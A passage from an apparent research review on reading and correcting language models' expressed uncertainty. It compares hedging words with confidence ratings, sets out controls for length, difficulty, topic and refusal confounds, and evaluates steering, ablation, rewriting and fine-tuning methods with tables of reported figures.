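This is good evidence that a property can be easy to read from hidden states without determining what the model does. It is weaker evidence that the model's replies failed to reflect its uncertainty. The answerable questions came from existing trivia and question-answering datasets, while the unanswerable ones included matters of opinion, so the probe may have detected the type of question. A thoughtful reply to a question of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, and declining an answerable question can be sensible if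 the model can't answer it correctly. A small language model classified which replies were abstentions, and the experimenters checked only 15 of its classifications by hand.

Abstention followed confidence more closely in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which used multiple-choice questions. After the analysis controlled for stated confidence and calibrated internal confidence, the remaining information about correctness in the hidden states predicted abstention no better than chance (AUROC 0.51). The model therefore seemed to abstain based on its confidence, with no sign that it also used other information about whether its answer was right.

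### Hedging words and stated numbers

Hedges look more informative than ratings in these studies, but none compares the two on equal terms. Ji and colleagues averaged expressed uncertainty over several answers, which reduces noise in a way a single numerical rating can't. In the weakest result for expressed uncertainty, Qwen2.5 7B on PopQA, its correlation with semantic entropy was only 0.08, about as low as the pooled figure of 0.086 for stated confidence in the Qwen2.5 family.

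Ratings and hedges seem to fail in different ways. Ratings cluster near the top of the scale and change with the format of the request. Most of the information in hedges is in whether the model hedges at all, and the choice of word adds little that carries over to other subjects. Hedges may also be rare unless a prompt asks for them. Ji and colleagues note that the models' original output contained few uncertain answers that weren't refusals.

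The geometric results for numerical ratings don't justify conclusions about hedging words. Miao and Ungar studied the direction for a rating from 0 to 100, and their experiments don't show how it relates to "maybe" or "probably". When Mazzaccara and colleagues amplified features to make a model write "might", its numerical ratings hardly changed.

To compare them fairly, a researcher could collect a hedged answer, a rating, a set of samples and the correct answer for every question, set the refusals aside and fit

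log(P(correct) / P(wrong)) = a + b × agreement + c × hedging + d × rating

If hedges help predict mistakes beyond what resampling and the rating predict, c should be negative on questions that weren't used to fit the model. If c is close to 0 but hedging predicts mistakes on its own, the hedges contain information that is also available from the other two measures. The test should include several subjects, because one value of c may not fit both trivia and science questions.

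## Ruling out length, difficulty, topic and refusal

If a model's wrong answers tend to be long, a direction that tracks length will predict its mistakes without encoding uncertainty. A direction that tracks hard questions or unfamiliar topics will do the same, and a direction built mostly from refusals can be mistaken for a hedging direction. Researchers can test for each of these confounds, often with data they already have.

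### Answer length

Braun and colleagues tested how well their U-Space score predicts mistakes in three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks three times: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and TriviaQA. On every benchmark, the median length of wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times that of correct ones. Predicting mistakes from the number of tokens in an answer and its working, with longer ones treated as less reliable, gave an average AUROC of 0.686.

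To control for length, Braun and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by token count, calculated AUROC within each group and averaged the results. This compares right answers only with wrong answers of similar length. Token count then had an AUROC of 0.524, slightly above chance because lengths still vary a little within a group.

The full score, the U-Lens, combines the U-Space directions with average next-token entropy. The table shows AUROC for all answers, then among answers of similar length. The averages for the directions alone and the length-controlled averages are calculated from each model's rounded results.

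| Score | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.701 → 0.521 | 0.677 → 0.527 | 0.678 → 0.523 | 0.686 → 0.524 |
| Average entropy alone | 0.683 → 0.661 | 0.728 → 0.689 | 0.608 → 0.626 | 0.673 → 0.659 |
| Directions alone | 0.731 → 0.663 | 0.715 → 0.667 | 0.685 → 0.676 | 0.710 → 0.669 |
| U-Lens (both) | 0.732 → 0.684 | 0.743 → 0.710 | 0.657 → 0.683 | 0.711 → 0.692 |

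The U-Lens beat every other method in the study once length was controlled. Its performance fell by 0.018 on average, with drops of 0.048 in Gemma and 0.033 in Qwen3.5 and a gain of 0.026 in Magistral. The directions alone lost about 0.042, more than twice as much as the full U-Lens score. The directions predict mistakes beyond what length explains, but some of their raw performance comes from length.

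Entropy alone achieves much of the U-Lens score's performance. Among answers of similar length, adding the directions to entropy raised AUROC by 0.034, and adding entropy to the directions raised it by 0.024. Across all answers, adding entropy to the directions barely changed AUROC on average, because it helped in Qwen3.5 and hurt in Magistral. The figure to cite as evidence about the directions themselves is therefore 0.669, not 0.711.

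Braun and colleagues also changed the length directly. For 24 easy questions, such as what color snow is, they kept Gemma's answer fixed and filled the space for its working with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3"). Counting should not affect uncertainty about the answer, so a good score should hardly change. Measures that add up uncertainty over tokens rose, while average entropy fell because the numbers were predictable. The direction score changed modestly and then levelled off, because it comes from a single token at the end of the working. Padding should lower the full U-Lens score, because that score includes average entropy.

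Length predicts mistakes in other models too. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that the length of a model's reasoning was about as useful as its stated confidence, and they linked this to reasoning training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes that link. On a set of mathematics problems, length predicted mistakes with an average AUROC of 0.872 in models with reasoning training and 0.878 in models without it. Studies of ordinary chat models therefore also need to control for length.

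Accuracy can rise and then fall as answers get longer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 93.3% for moderately long answers and fell to 44.4% for the longest tenth. QwQ-32B's accuracy declined much less. Subtracting a linear effect of length would leave some of this pattern in the scores, so it is safer to group answers by length, separately for each model.

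Length reflects more than the difficulty of the question. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared right and wrong answers to the same problems in two small reasoning models and found that the wrong ones were more than 5,500 tokens longer on average. Comparing answers to the same question therefore doesn't remove the effect of length.

Controlling for length can also remove part of the uncertainty signal if a model writes more because it is unsure. A study should therefore report both the AUROC for all answers, which shows how useful a score is in practice, and the length-controlled AUROC, which shows what the score adds to a token count.

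### Questions that are hard for any model

Many studies read the hidden state at the last token of the question. Every sampled answer to a question starts from that same state, so a direction read there can only rank questions, not distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Some questions are hard for every model, so the ranking may partly reflect that shared difficulty.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes at this position to predict whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer trivia questions correctly. The probes also worked on other sets of knowledge questions, where they predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reasonably conclude that the probes detected more than the quirks of one dataset. But a probe that detected obscurity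 would also work across datasets, because obscure questions are hard in all of them.

The cheapest check is to predict success from the words of the question alone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compared linear probes with a baseline called TF-IDF, which counts the words in each question and gives rare words more weight. The AUROCs below are for predicting whether the most common of five sampled answers would be right:

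| Questions | Model | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.838 | 0.771 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.845 | 0.761 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.717 | 0.582 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.784 | 0.568 |
| AIME | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.712 | 0.529 |
| AIME | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.765 | 0.840 |

On MATH, the smaller model's probe scored 0.838, where chance is 0.5. Word counts scored 0.771, so they achieved about 80% of the probe's advantage over chance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe scored 0.717, and word counts achieved only 38% of its advantage. Without the word-count baseline, the MATH score would look like much stronger evidence of self-knowledge than the GSM8K score, although the probe's lead over word counts was twice as large on GSM8K. On AIME competition problems, word counts beat the larger model's probe.

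Word counts can miss difficulty that a language model would recognise. A stricter baseline is a probe on another model's hidden states, trained to predict the first model's success. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They calculated

own-state advantage = AUROC from the model's own states − best AUROC from another model's states

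Over all questions, the advantage was small or absent. On TriviaQA it was 0.018 for Gemma, 0.000 for Llama and −0.010 for Qwen when the alternatives included a larger model, Qwen3 32B. For mathematics, an encoder model's embeddings of the questions predicted a model's success as well as its own hidden states did. An accuracy probe can therefore work well without using anything specific to the model whose accuracy it predicts.

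One reason is that the models succeeded and failed on the same questions about 75 to 80% of the time. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states had a small advantage (0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA), which appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. On mathematics questions, they still had no advantage.

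This test puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. During training, signs that Gemma will succeed help to predict that Llama will too, but on questions where only one of them succeeds, the same signs predict the wrong result for Llama. Llama's own probe could therefore be more accurate without using any information specific to Llama. However, this can only happen if Gemma's states contain information about Gemma's own success, so the result still suggests that models hold some private information about facts. Comparing Llama's probe with an encoder model's probe on the same subset would avoid the problem, because an encoder doesn't answer questions.

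Hidden states taken after the answer differ between samples, so a researcher can compare right and wrong answers to the same question, which completely removes the effect of question difficulty. Cho and colleagues used such pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Length alone predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of only 0.54, so it can't explain their probes' high scores. However, the answers came with the dataset, so the result doesn't show that the probes would detect the models' own mistakes equally well.

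### Topics and transfer

A probe can also score well by detecting the topic. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about capital cities and 30 of 100 about birth dates. A probe that detects only the topic gives every capital question one score and every birth-date question a lower one. There are 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probe ranks 90 × 70 = 6,300 of them correctly and ties on 3,000, which count as half, so its AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.81 overall, but 0.5 within either topic.

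Calculating AUROC within each topic therefore exposes this shortcut. The researcher should also train the probe on all topics but one and test it on the remaining topic. A random split of the questions isn't enough, because the probe would see birth dates in both training and testing.

Braun and colleagues tested whether probes transfer between their four benchmarks. They fitted each probe to 256 labelled answers from one benchmark, used another 256 to choose its settings, and applied it unchanged to the other three benchmarks.

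| Model | Linear probe, same benchmark → others | Difference in means, same benchmark → others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.810 → 0.649 | 0.773 → 0.731 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.792 → 0.659 | 0.722 → 0.687 |
| Magistral Small | 0.754 → 0.616 | 0.700 → 0.686 |

The linear probes did better than the difference in means on familiar questions but much worse on new ones. Topic may explain some of the loss, but so may noise, since 256 examples are few for hidden states with thousands of dimensions. The difference in means is less able to use axes that hardly vary. So a failed transfer is weak evidence that a model lacks a shared signal until the researcher has tried a simpler probe or more data.

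Successful transfer also needs a length control, because wrong answers were longer on all four benchmarks. Among answers of similar length, the transferred difference in means scored only 0.673, 0.631 and 0.624, so part of the transferred signal was apparently length. But length can also transfer badly. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, the AUROC of length fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 on unfamiliar questions in all eight models.

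When Cho and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA probes to HaluEval, a hallucination dataset, AUROC ranged from 0.18 to 0.47. They say HaluEval tests whether summaries are faithful and conclude that their signal is specific to factual questions. But probes that found nothing relevant should have scored near 0.5. Reversing the output of the probe that scored 0.18 would give 0.82, so its direction tracks something that separates HaluEval's two classes, but with the opposite sign. The first things to check would be differences in length or style between the classes.

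### Refusals among the hedged answers

At the uncertainty cutoff of 0.9 that Ji and colleagues used, most of the hedged group may be refusals, because even an answer with three hedges scores only 0.4 in their judge's examples, against 1 for a refusal. If a share r of the samples are refusals and all the rest hedge that heavily, the average reaches 0.9 only when

r + 0.4(1 − r) ≥ 0.9, so r ≥ 0.83

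The judge may have scored some hedged answers higher than its examples suggest, which would lower this figure. Still, a group selected this way probably contains few answers like "maybe Bournemouth".

The effect on the direction follows from how averages work. If a share r of the examples in the uncertain group are refusals and the rest are hedged answers, then

d = r × d_refusal + (1 − r) × d_hedge

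where d_refusal is the difference in means between refusals and plain answers, and d_hedge is the difference between hedged and plain answers. Suppose r is 0.8 and the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine of d with d_refusal is then 0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.97, while its cosine with d_hedge is only 0.24. A researcher could call d a hedging direction although it mostly represents refusal.

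A probe meant to detect uncertainty is more likely to detect refusal instead if it reads the hidden state before the answer. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on the last token of the prompt, before Llama 3.1 8B had written anything. They tested whether the probes could predict when the model would decline to answer, using two datasets that included unanswerable questions and counting only high-confidence predictions. These covered over 15% of the questions in one dataset and 44% in the other, and over 90% of them were right. The same approach failed to predict wrong multiple-choice answers. The state before an answer may therefore contain clearer signs of a coming refusal than of a coming mistake.

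To separate the two, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Remove every question for which any sample is an abstention.
2. Choose hedged and plain answers from what remains, using a lower cutoff if necessary, and compute d_hedge.
3. Compute d_refusal from abstentions and plain answers, using separate questions.
4. Compare the directions, then steer with each and count hedged answers and refusals separately.

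If steering with d_hedge adds "maybe" while the model still gives an answer, and steering with d_refusal makes it decline, the distinction between hedging and refusal is real. If both directions mainly produce refusals, the model may use one direction for hedging and refusal, or the hedged group may still contain refusals worded as hedges, such as "I can't verify this, but it could be Leeds". Raising the steering strength gradually helps, because Ji and colleagues' direction produced hedges at low strength and a refusal at high strength.

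A second comparison should use refusals of harmful requests. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work that traced such refusals to a single direction. A refusal to explain how to build a weapon doesn't express doubt about the answer, so a hedging direction shouldn't separate such refusals from plain answers.

### Hedged wording or a wrong answer?

Even without refusals, hedging and mistakes often occur together. Suppose a model hedges in 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. A direction that only registers the presence of a hedge would predict mistakes with an AUROC of

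0.6 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.70

To find out what the direction tracks, a researcher can collect equal numbers of right and wrong answers, half of each hedged, and compare the average projections of the four groups. The values below are invented, and each direction points towards more hedging or more mistakes.

| Direction | Plain, right | Plain, wrong | Hedged, right | Hedged, wrong | Wording effect | Correctness effect |
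|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy only | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixture | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The wording effect is the mean of the hedged groups minus the mean of the plain groups. The correctness effect is the mean of the wrong groups minus the mean of the right groups. For the mixture, these are 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and 2.75 − 1.75 = 1. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation within the groups makes the effects comparable across directions.

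If the hidden state comes after the answer, the researcher can easily fill the four groups (right or wrong, hedged or unhedged) by sampling a right and a wrong answer to the same question and adding "Maybe" to a copy of each. The researcher then reads the hidden state at the final full stop of all four answers. Because the model didn't produce these hedges, the researcher also needs to confirm the result on answers that the model hedged by itself. Adding a hedge to the answer doesn't change a hidden state at the end of the question, so in that case the researcher has to sort questions by how the model goes on to answer them and match the four groups for difficulty and topic.

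Paraphrasing the answers is not a substitute for this design because it doesn't separate hedging from correctness. Cho and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each answer and found that hidden states varied 17 times more between answers than between paraphrases of one answer. But a paraphrase of "it may be Leeds" is likely to keep the doubt, as in "it's possibly Leeds".

A correctness effect also doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Models are usually less consistent when they are wrong, so a direction that tracks the model's own confidence would produce the same pattern as the "accuracy only" row. Comparing right and wrong answers that have the same level of agreement among samples would separate these possibilities.

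Braun and colleagues' data help rule out the possibility that the U-Lens was just detecting doubt the model had already written down. Counting the uncertainty words in the models' working predicted mistakes poorly, with AUROCs of 0.521 to 0.586 among answers of similar length. About 77% of Gemma's answers had no such words in their working, and on those the U-Lens still scored 0.686.

### Shuffled labels

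Choosing the best of many layers and positions can considerably inflate a probe's measured performance. On a test set with 60 right and 40 wrong answers, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard deviation of about 0.06. If a researcher tried 480 independent useless scores on those answers and kept the best, its AUROC would be about 0.68 on average.

Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the real figure is hard to calculate, but shuffling the labels gives an estimate. The researcher randomly reassigns "right" and "wrong" between questions and repeats the procedure, including the choice of layer and penalty. If none of 99 shuffles does as well as the real labels, the p-value is 1/100. When a question has several samples, their labels should move together, because treating them as separate questions would make chance results look rarer than they are.

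This test rules out only chance. A direction that tracks length or topic passes it easily, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and mistakes.

A more structured *control task* can show whether a probe might be relying on topic recognition. The researcher tosses a coin for each topic and gives all its questions the resulting label, so that every question about capitals might be a 1 and every question about birth dates a 0. The labels are arbitrary, but a probe that recognises topics can learn them. If it reaches 0.80 on the real labels and 0.78 on the coin-toss labels, it could have reached the first score by recognising topics. On topics left out of training, the coin-toss score should average 0.5 over many repeats, and only a real score that stays above this is evidence that the probe detects more than topic.

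### From open models to larger closed ones

Most of the evidence on hedging directions comes from open models with about 3 to 31 billion parameters. Outside researchers usually can't repeat these tests on the leading commercial models. *SELFDOUBT* points out that commercial reasoning services don't reveal logits or the probabilities of reasoning tokens, let alone hidden states. The companies can run such tests themselves, as the Jacobian lens results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 show.

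Some patterns hold as open models get larger. Ashok and May's probes improved with model size. When Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen3 32B, it also had a small own-state advantage on two of the three factual datasets and none in mathematics. But models of similar size can differ widely. In Braun and colleagues' results, entropy was the better single score in Qwen3.5, while the directions were better in Magistral. An AUROC from a 27-billion-parameter model is therefore a poor predictor of the AUROC for a model many times larger. The list of things to check carries over best, because a larger model's wrong answers may also be longer or concentrated in certain topics.

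Stronger models also make fewer mistakes on a given benchmark, so grading errors can make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of all answers, those errors account for a tenth of the apparent mistakes of a model marked wrong on 20% of questions, but two-fifths for a model marked wrong on 5%. A direction could then look worse in the stronger model only because it doesn't predict the grader's errors. Researchers who compare models of different sizes should use harder questions for the larger ones and check the apparent mistakes by hand.

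## Using the directions to correct what a model says

Correcting a model's expressed uncertainty requires a target for how sure it should sound on each question and a way to move its output towards that target. Three of the studies move the output by changing hidden states while the model runs. All three report large improvements, but none reports AUROC after the correction, so it is hard to tell whether the new hedges and ratings separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

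### Hedging more when the samples disagree

Ji and colleagues call their method Mechanistic Uncertainty Calibration. Its target is semantic entropy, so it aims for faithfulness rather than accuracy:

1. Sample several answers to a question, compute their semantic entropy and divide it by its maximum, ln N for N samples. The result, su, lies between 0 and 1.
2. Score how uncertain the answers sound. This is vu, also between 0 and 1.
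3. Use both numbers to predict whether the answer is a hallucination, and leave it alone if the prediction is no.
4. Otherwise, set the steering strength to α = su − vu, with a minimum of 0 and an upper limit chosen for each model.
5. Generate the answer again while adding α times the hedging direction to the hidden states.

If ten samples have an entropy of 1.83, su is 1.83 / 2.30 = 0.80. If vu is 0.10, α is 0.70. Because α can't be negative, the method never makes a model sound more certain. It also misses mistakes that the model repeats in every sample, because the entropy is then 0.

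The gap su − vu in the formula can't exceed 1, but the limits were 3 for Qwen2.5 7B and 4 for Llama 3.1 70B, and one printed example uses a strength of 1.4. The researchers presumably rescaled the gap, but the formula doesn't show how, so anyone repeating the work should check the researchers' code.

The table gives percentages of all questions, averaged over TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. Ji and colleagues counted every wrong answer given before steering as confident, because hedged answers that weren't refusals were rare.

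| Model | Confident wrong answers | Hedged wrong answers after steering | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

In the smaller Llama model, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 points. Of these, 3.4 points became hedged wrong answers and 6.7 became refusals, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from not answering. Another 2.1 points of refusals replaced correct answers. The aim was to increase hedging, which accounted for more of the improvement in Qwen2.5 and the larger Llama.

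Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and a refusal scores 0, the smaller Llama's score changes by 6.7k − 2.1 points per 100 questions, which is a gain when k is above about 0.31. But steering should also have to outperform a much simpler method, in which a program puts "I'm not sure, but" in front of every flagged answer. This would add a hedge without losing any correct answers.

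Steering removed some correct answers because irrelevant details had inflated the entropy. When asked about the 2013 Grand National, for example, the model had named the right winner in every sample that Ji and colleagues printed, but after steering it replied that it had no access to real-time data.

Random vectors also produced part of the improvement. On TriviaQA, they reduced the smaller Llama's confident wrong answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the hedging direction reduced them to 19.0%. Random vectors thus achieved about three-quarters of the hedging direction's reduction on TriviaQA, 36% on NQ-Open and 40% on PopQA. Some of this reduction may come from how answers were counted. After steering, a wrong answer counted as confident only if its uncertainty score was below a threshold, so any answer that was already hedged would have dropped out of the total without changing.

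In the same model, the average correlation between expressed uncertainty and semantic entropy rose from 0.34 to 0.55. This shows that the control works, but some of the increase was by design, because the steering strength depends on the entropy.

A wider gap in uncertainty scores between wrong and right answers would be better evidence that the model can tell them apart. On NQ-Open, the average score rose by 0.17 for incorrect responses and by 0.07 for correct ones. However, if the incorrect responses include refusals and each refusal scores 1, most of the apparent gain came from additional refusals, and the average for the remaining wrong answers rose only from about 0.23 to 0.26.

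Sampling several answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Ji and colleagues also tried predicting both su and vu with probes on the question's last token. On PopQA, the rate of confident wrong answers was 29.7% with the probe version, 21.6% with sampling, and 33.7% without steering. The probe version also made correct answers sound much less certain, with an average score of 0.39 instead of 0.20.

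### Steering a rating towards predicted accuracy

Miao and Ungar correct stated confidence instead of hedges, and their target is the model's chance of being right. Their pipeline has two stages. The first sets the target:

1. Have the model solve training questions and mark its answers. Train a ridge probe to predict correctness from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.
2. Convert the probe's output into a probability with isotonic regression, fitted on validation questions.

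The second stage makes the model state that number:

3. On validation questions, ask only for a confidence rating and steer with 41 strengths from −2 to 2. Record the average rating at each strength.
4. Fit a curve through these averages and read it backwards to find the strength that gives the target rating.
5. Steer the model with that strength on the new question, collect 50 ratings and average them.

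For example, Mistral 7B's average rating on MATH was 23.1% at a strength of −0.75 and 51.4% at −0.50. If the target is 40%, a straight line between these points gives

α = −0.75 + 0.25 × (40 − 23.1) / (51.4 − 23.1) = −0.60

The curve is an average over questions, so the rating on any particular question may miss its target. The curve can also be flat, as it was for Mistral, whose average was 64.7% at strengths of both 0 and 0.25. It therefore can't be used to choose a strength in that range.

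Miao and Ungar report the following results on MATH, on a percentage scale:

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 → 3.7 | 8.4 → 2.4 | 20.2 → 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 → 3.3 | 15.9 → 2.1 | 40.0 → 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 → 10.7 | 16.7 → 3.5 | 36.9 → 11.8 |

They describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement in calibration, though the ECE ratios in the table range from 3.4 to 10.6. Steering also beat SteerConf, which combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts and had an ECE of 19.5 to 46.3.

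These Brier scores are much lower than those in most other studies because they compare two averages for each question, the mean of 50 ratings and the accuracy of 50 solutions. If a question has accuracy a and the model states confidence c, the expected Brier score for a single answer is

(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

and the question-level score keeps only the first term. With a = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the question-level score is 0.01 and the single-answer score is 0.26. Averaging also hides variation in the ratings. A user who asks once gets one rating, which may be far from the mean of 50.

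A constant forecast of the mean accuracy would again have an ECE of 0. Its question-level Brier score would equal the variance of accuracy between questions, so it would match Mistral's 2.1 if the standard deviation were about 14.5 points. Accuracy on MATH probably varies more than that, and if so, the steered ratings distinguish between questions. Reporting the constant forecast's score or an AUROC would show whether they do.

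The most useful missing comparison is between the steered ratings and the probability they are steered toward. The probe and isotonic regression produce that calibrated probability before any steering, so a program could simply print it. Steering can only reproduce it, usually with some error, so the improvement in calibration comes from the probe and isotonic regression. These were fitted to correctness labels, which were not used to adjust the unsteered ratings. A fair test would recalibrate the unsteered ratings with the same labels.

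The design keeps steering from changing the model's answers, because the model solves the problem in a separate run without steering. When Miao and Ungar steered the model while it was also solving the problem, stronger steering reduced its accuracy.

### Weakening the components that raise confidence

Zhao and colleagues don't set a target for each question. They took the ten components that contributed most to high ratings on confident mistakes and changed their outputs at the last token before the rating. They did this in two ways:

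- *Mean ablation* replaces each component's output with its average over prompts in which the true answer had replaced the model's wrong one.
- *Steering* subtracts a multiple of an average "overconfidence" direction from each output, which preserves more of what is specific to the question.

Both apply the same change to every question, whether the answer is right or wrong. They apply it after the model has written its answer, so accuracy can't fall.

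In Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, mean ablation reduced ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. This looks like near-perfect calibration, but suppose the model is right on 20% of the questions and always states 20% confidence. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is

0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.160

So if the model's accuracy is about 20%, giving every answer the same rating would do as well as the edited ratings. Zhao and colleagues don't make this comparison. With so little miscalibration, a Brier score of 0.161 implies an accuracy of at least about 20%. At 25%, the constant rating would score 0.188, so the edited ratings would contain some information. An accuracy near 20% is plausible, since the larger Llama 3.1 8B answered 23.5% of PopQA questions correctly in Ji and colleagues' experiments, though with a different prompt.

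The steering results show that the lowest ECE wasn't the best outcome. At a strength of 0.5, steering had a higher ECE than mean ablation (0.063 against 0.018) but a lower Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). The answers were the same under both methods, so the part of the Brier score that depends on overall accuracy was also the same. Steering's lower Brier score must therefore come from better resolution. Choosing by ECE would have favored mean ablation, which discarded more information about which answers were right.

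Low ECE and weak discrimination occur together on this dataset. In Xia and colleagues' PopQA results for instruction-tuned models, one attention-based method had an average ECE of 0.05 but an AUROC of only 0.61, while the probability of the answer's words had an ECE of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.83. Recalibration could fix the second method's scale, but it couldn't make the first method better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

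On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the edits helped less. Always stating 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the accuracy, because every stated probability is off by 0.5. The best steering strength lowered Llama's score from 0.265 to 0.242, which is slightly better than 0.25. It lowered Qwen2.5 3B's from 0.310 to 0.263, which is still worse.

Zhao and colleagues also compared their edits with methods that adjust the ratings after the model has given them. The values are ECEs:

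| Model and questions | Unedited | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Mean ablation | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.374 | 0.103 |

Platt scaling beat both edits in all four cases, even though the comparison favored steering. The researchers fitted Platt scaling on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, but they chose the best steering strength on the same questions they used to report its ECE. As long as its slope is positive, Platt scaling also keeps the ratings in the same order, so it can't make discrimination worse. It does need marked answers to half of the questions, whereas the edits use a small set of confident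 mistakes with known correct answers. Zhao and colleagues present their edits as a complement to methods like Platt scaling.

Mean ablation was also unreliable. In Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced ECE from 0.647 to 0.155 on PopQA but only from 0.626 to 0.615 on NQ-Open. Steering reduced ECE on both, to 0.068 on PopQA and 0.109 on NQ-Open.

Changing the prompt may remove some of the same overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested six open models and found that they were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. In Zhao and colleagues' setup, the answer appears in the model's own turn, so a useful test would be to present it as the user's and measure how much overconfidence is left for the circuit edits to remove.

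*Calibration Across Layers* (2025) reports a related intervention on models answering MMLU questions. Moving hidden states along a few directions reduced ECE and the largest calibration error in any bin without harming accuracy. A constant forecast can also do well on both measures, so the result needs the same check on discrimination.

### Rewriting the answer or retraining the model

Researchers can also correct the wording without touching hidden states. Yeh and colleagues built a system that rewrites finished answers:

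1. Estimate the confidence in an answer from its wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 samples, and represent it as a Beta distribution.
2. Correct the distribution's mean with Platt scaling, fitted to marked answers from 30% of the dataset.
3. Search a list of hedges, each with its own Beta distribution, for the 30 whose means are closest to the corrected mean. Keep the five whose whole distributions match best.
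4. Give the answer and these five hedges to another language model, which rewrites the answer.

Rewriting with agreement among samples as the signal reduced a version of ECE for distributions by 45 to 59% on three question sets, averaged over five models. The reduction was still 30 to 62% when the Platt scaling was fitted on a different question set. Choosing hedges from the list also conveyed the target more reliably than giving the rewriting model the distribution and letting it choose the words.

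Part of this success comes from using the same three language models to assign distributions to the hedges and to score the rewritten answers. If their estimate of how sure "presumably" sounds to people is wrong, the error affects both the choice of that word and the final score. Human ratings of the rewritten answers would provide an independent test. The method's main advantage over steering is that its wording-based version needs only the model's text, so it can work with commercial models.

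Fine-tuning aims to make a model hedge appropriately by default. Tao and colleagues took 200 SimpleQA questions and used the semantic uncertainty of Qwen3-8B's answers to assign each question to one of five confidence levels. Larger models had written sentences at every level, and the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 40 sentences at the assigned level for each question. They then tested it on other questions. The ECEs leave out refusals, while the AUROCs count them as zero confidence:

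| Version of Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | NQ-Open: ECE | NQ-Open: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, plain prompt | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Original, told to hedge when unsure | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| Fine-tuned, plain prompt | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |

On NQ-Open, fine-tuning improved calibration and raised discrimination from chance level to 0.733. On SimpleQA, which supplied the training questions, telling the original model to hedge gave better results than fine-tuning on both measures. The fine-tuned model was still extremely overconfident on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.755.

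The AUROC gains could come from better hedges or from more refusals of questions the model would have got wrong. Reporting AUROC with refusals excluded would separate the two effects. Fine-tuning can also change the answers. The larger models wrote their training sentences around the reference answer, so some taught Qwen3-8B to state, with a hedge, facts it might not have known. Steering during a separate rating step avoids this problem.

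### What a successful correction proves

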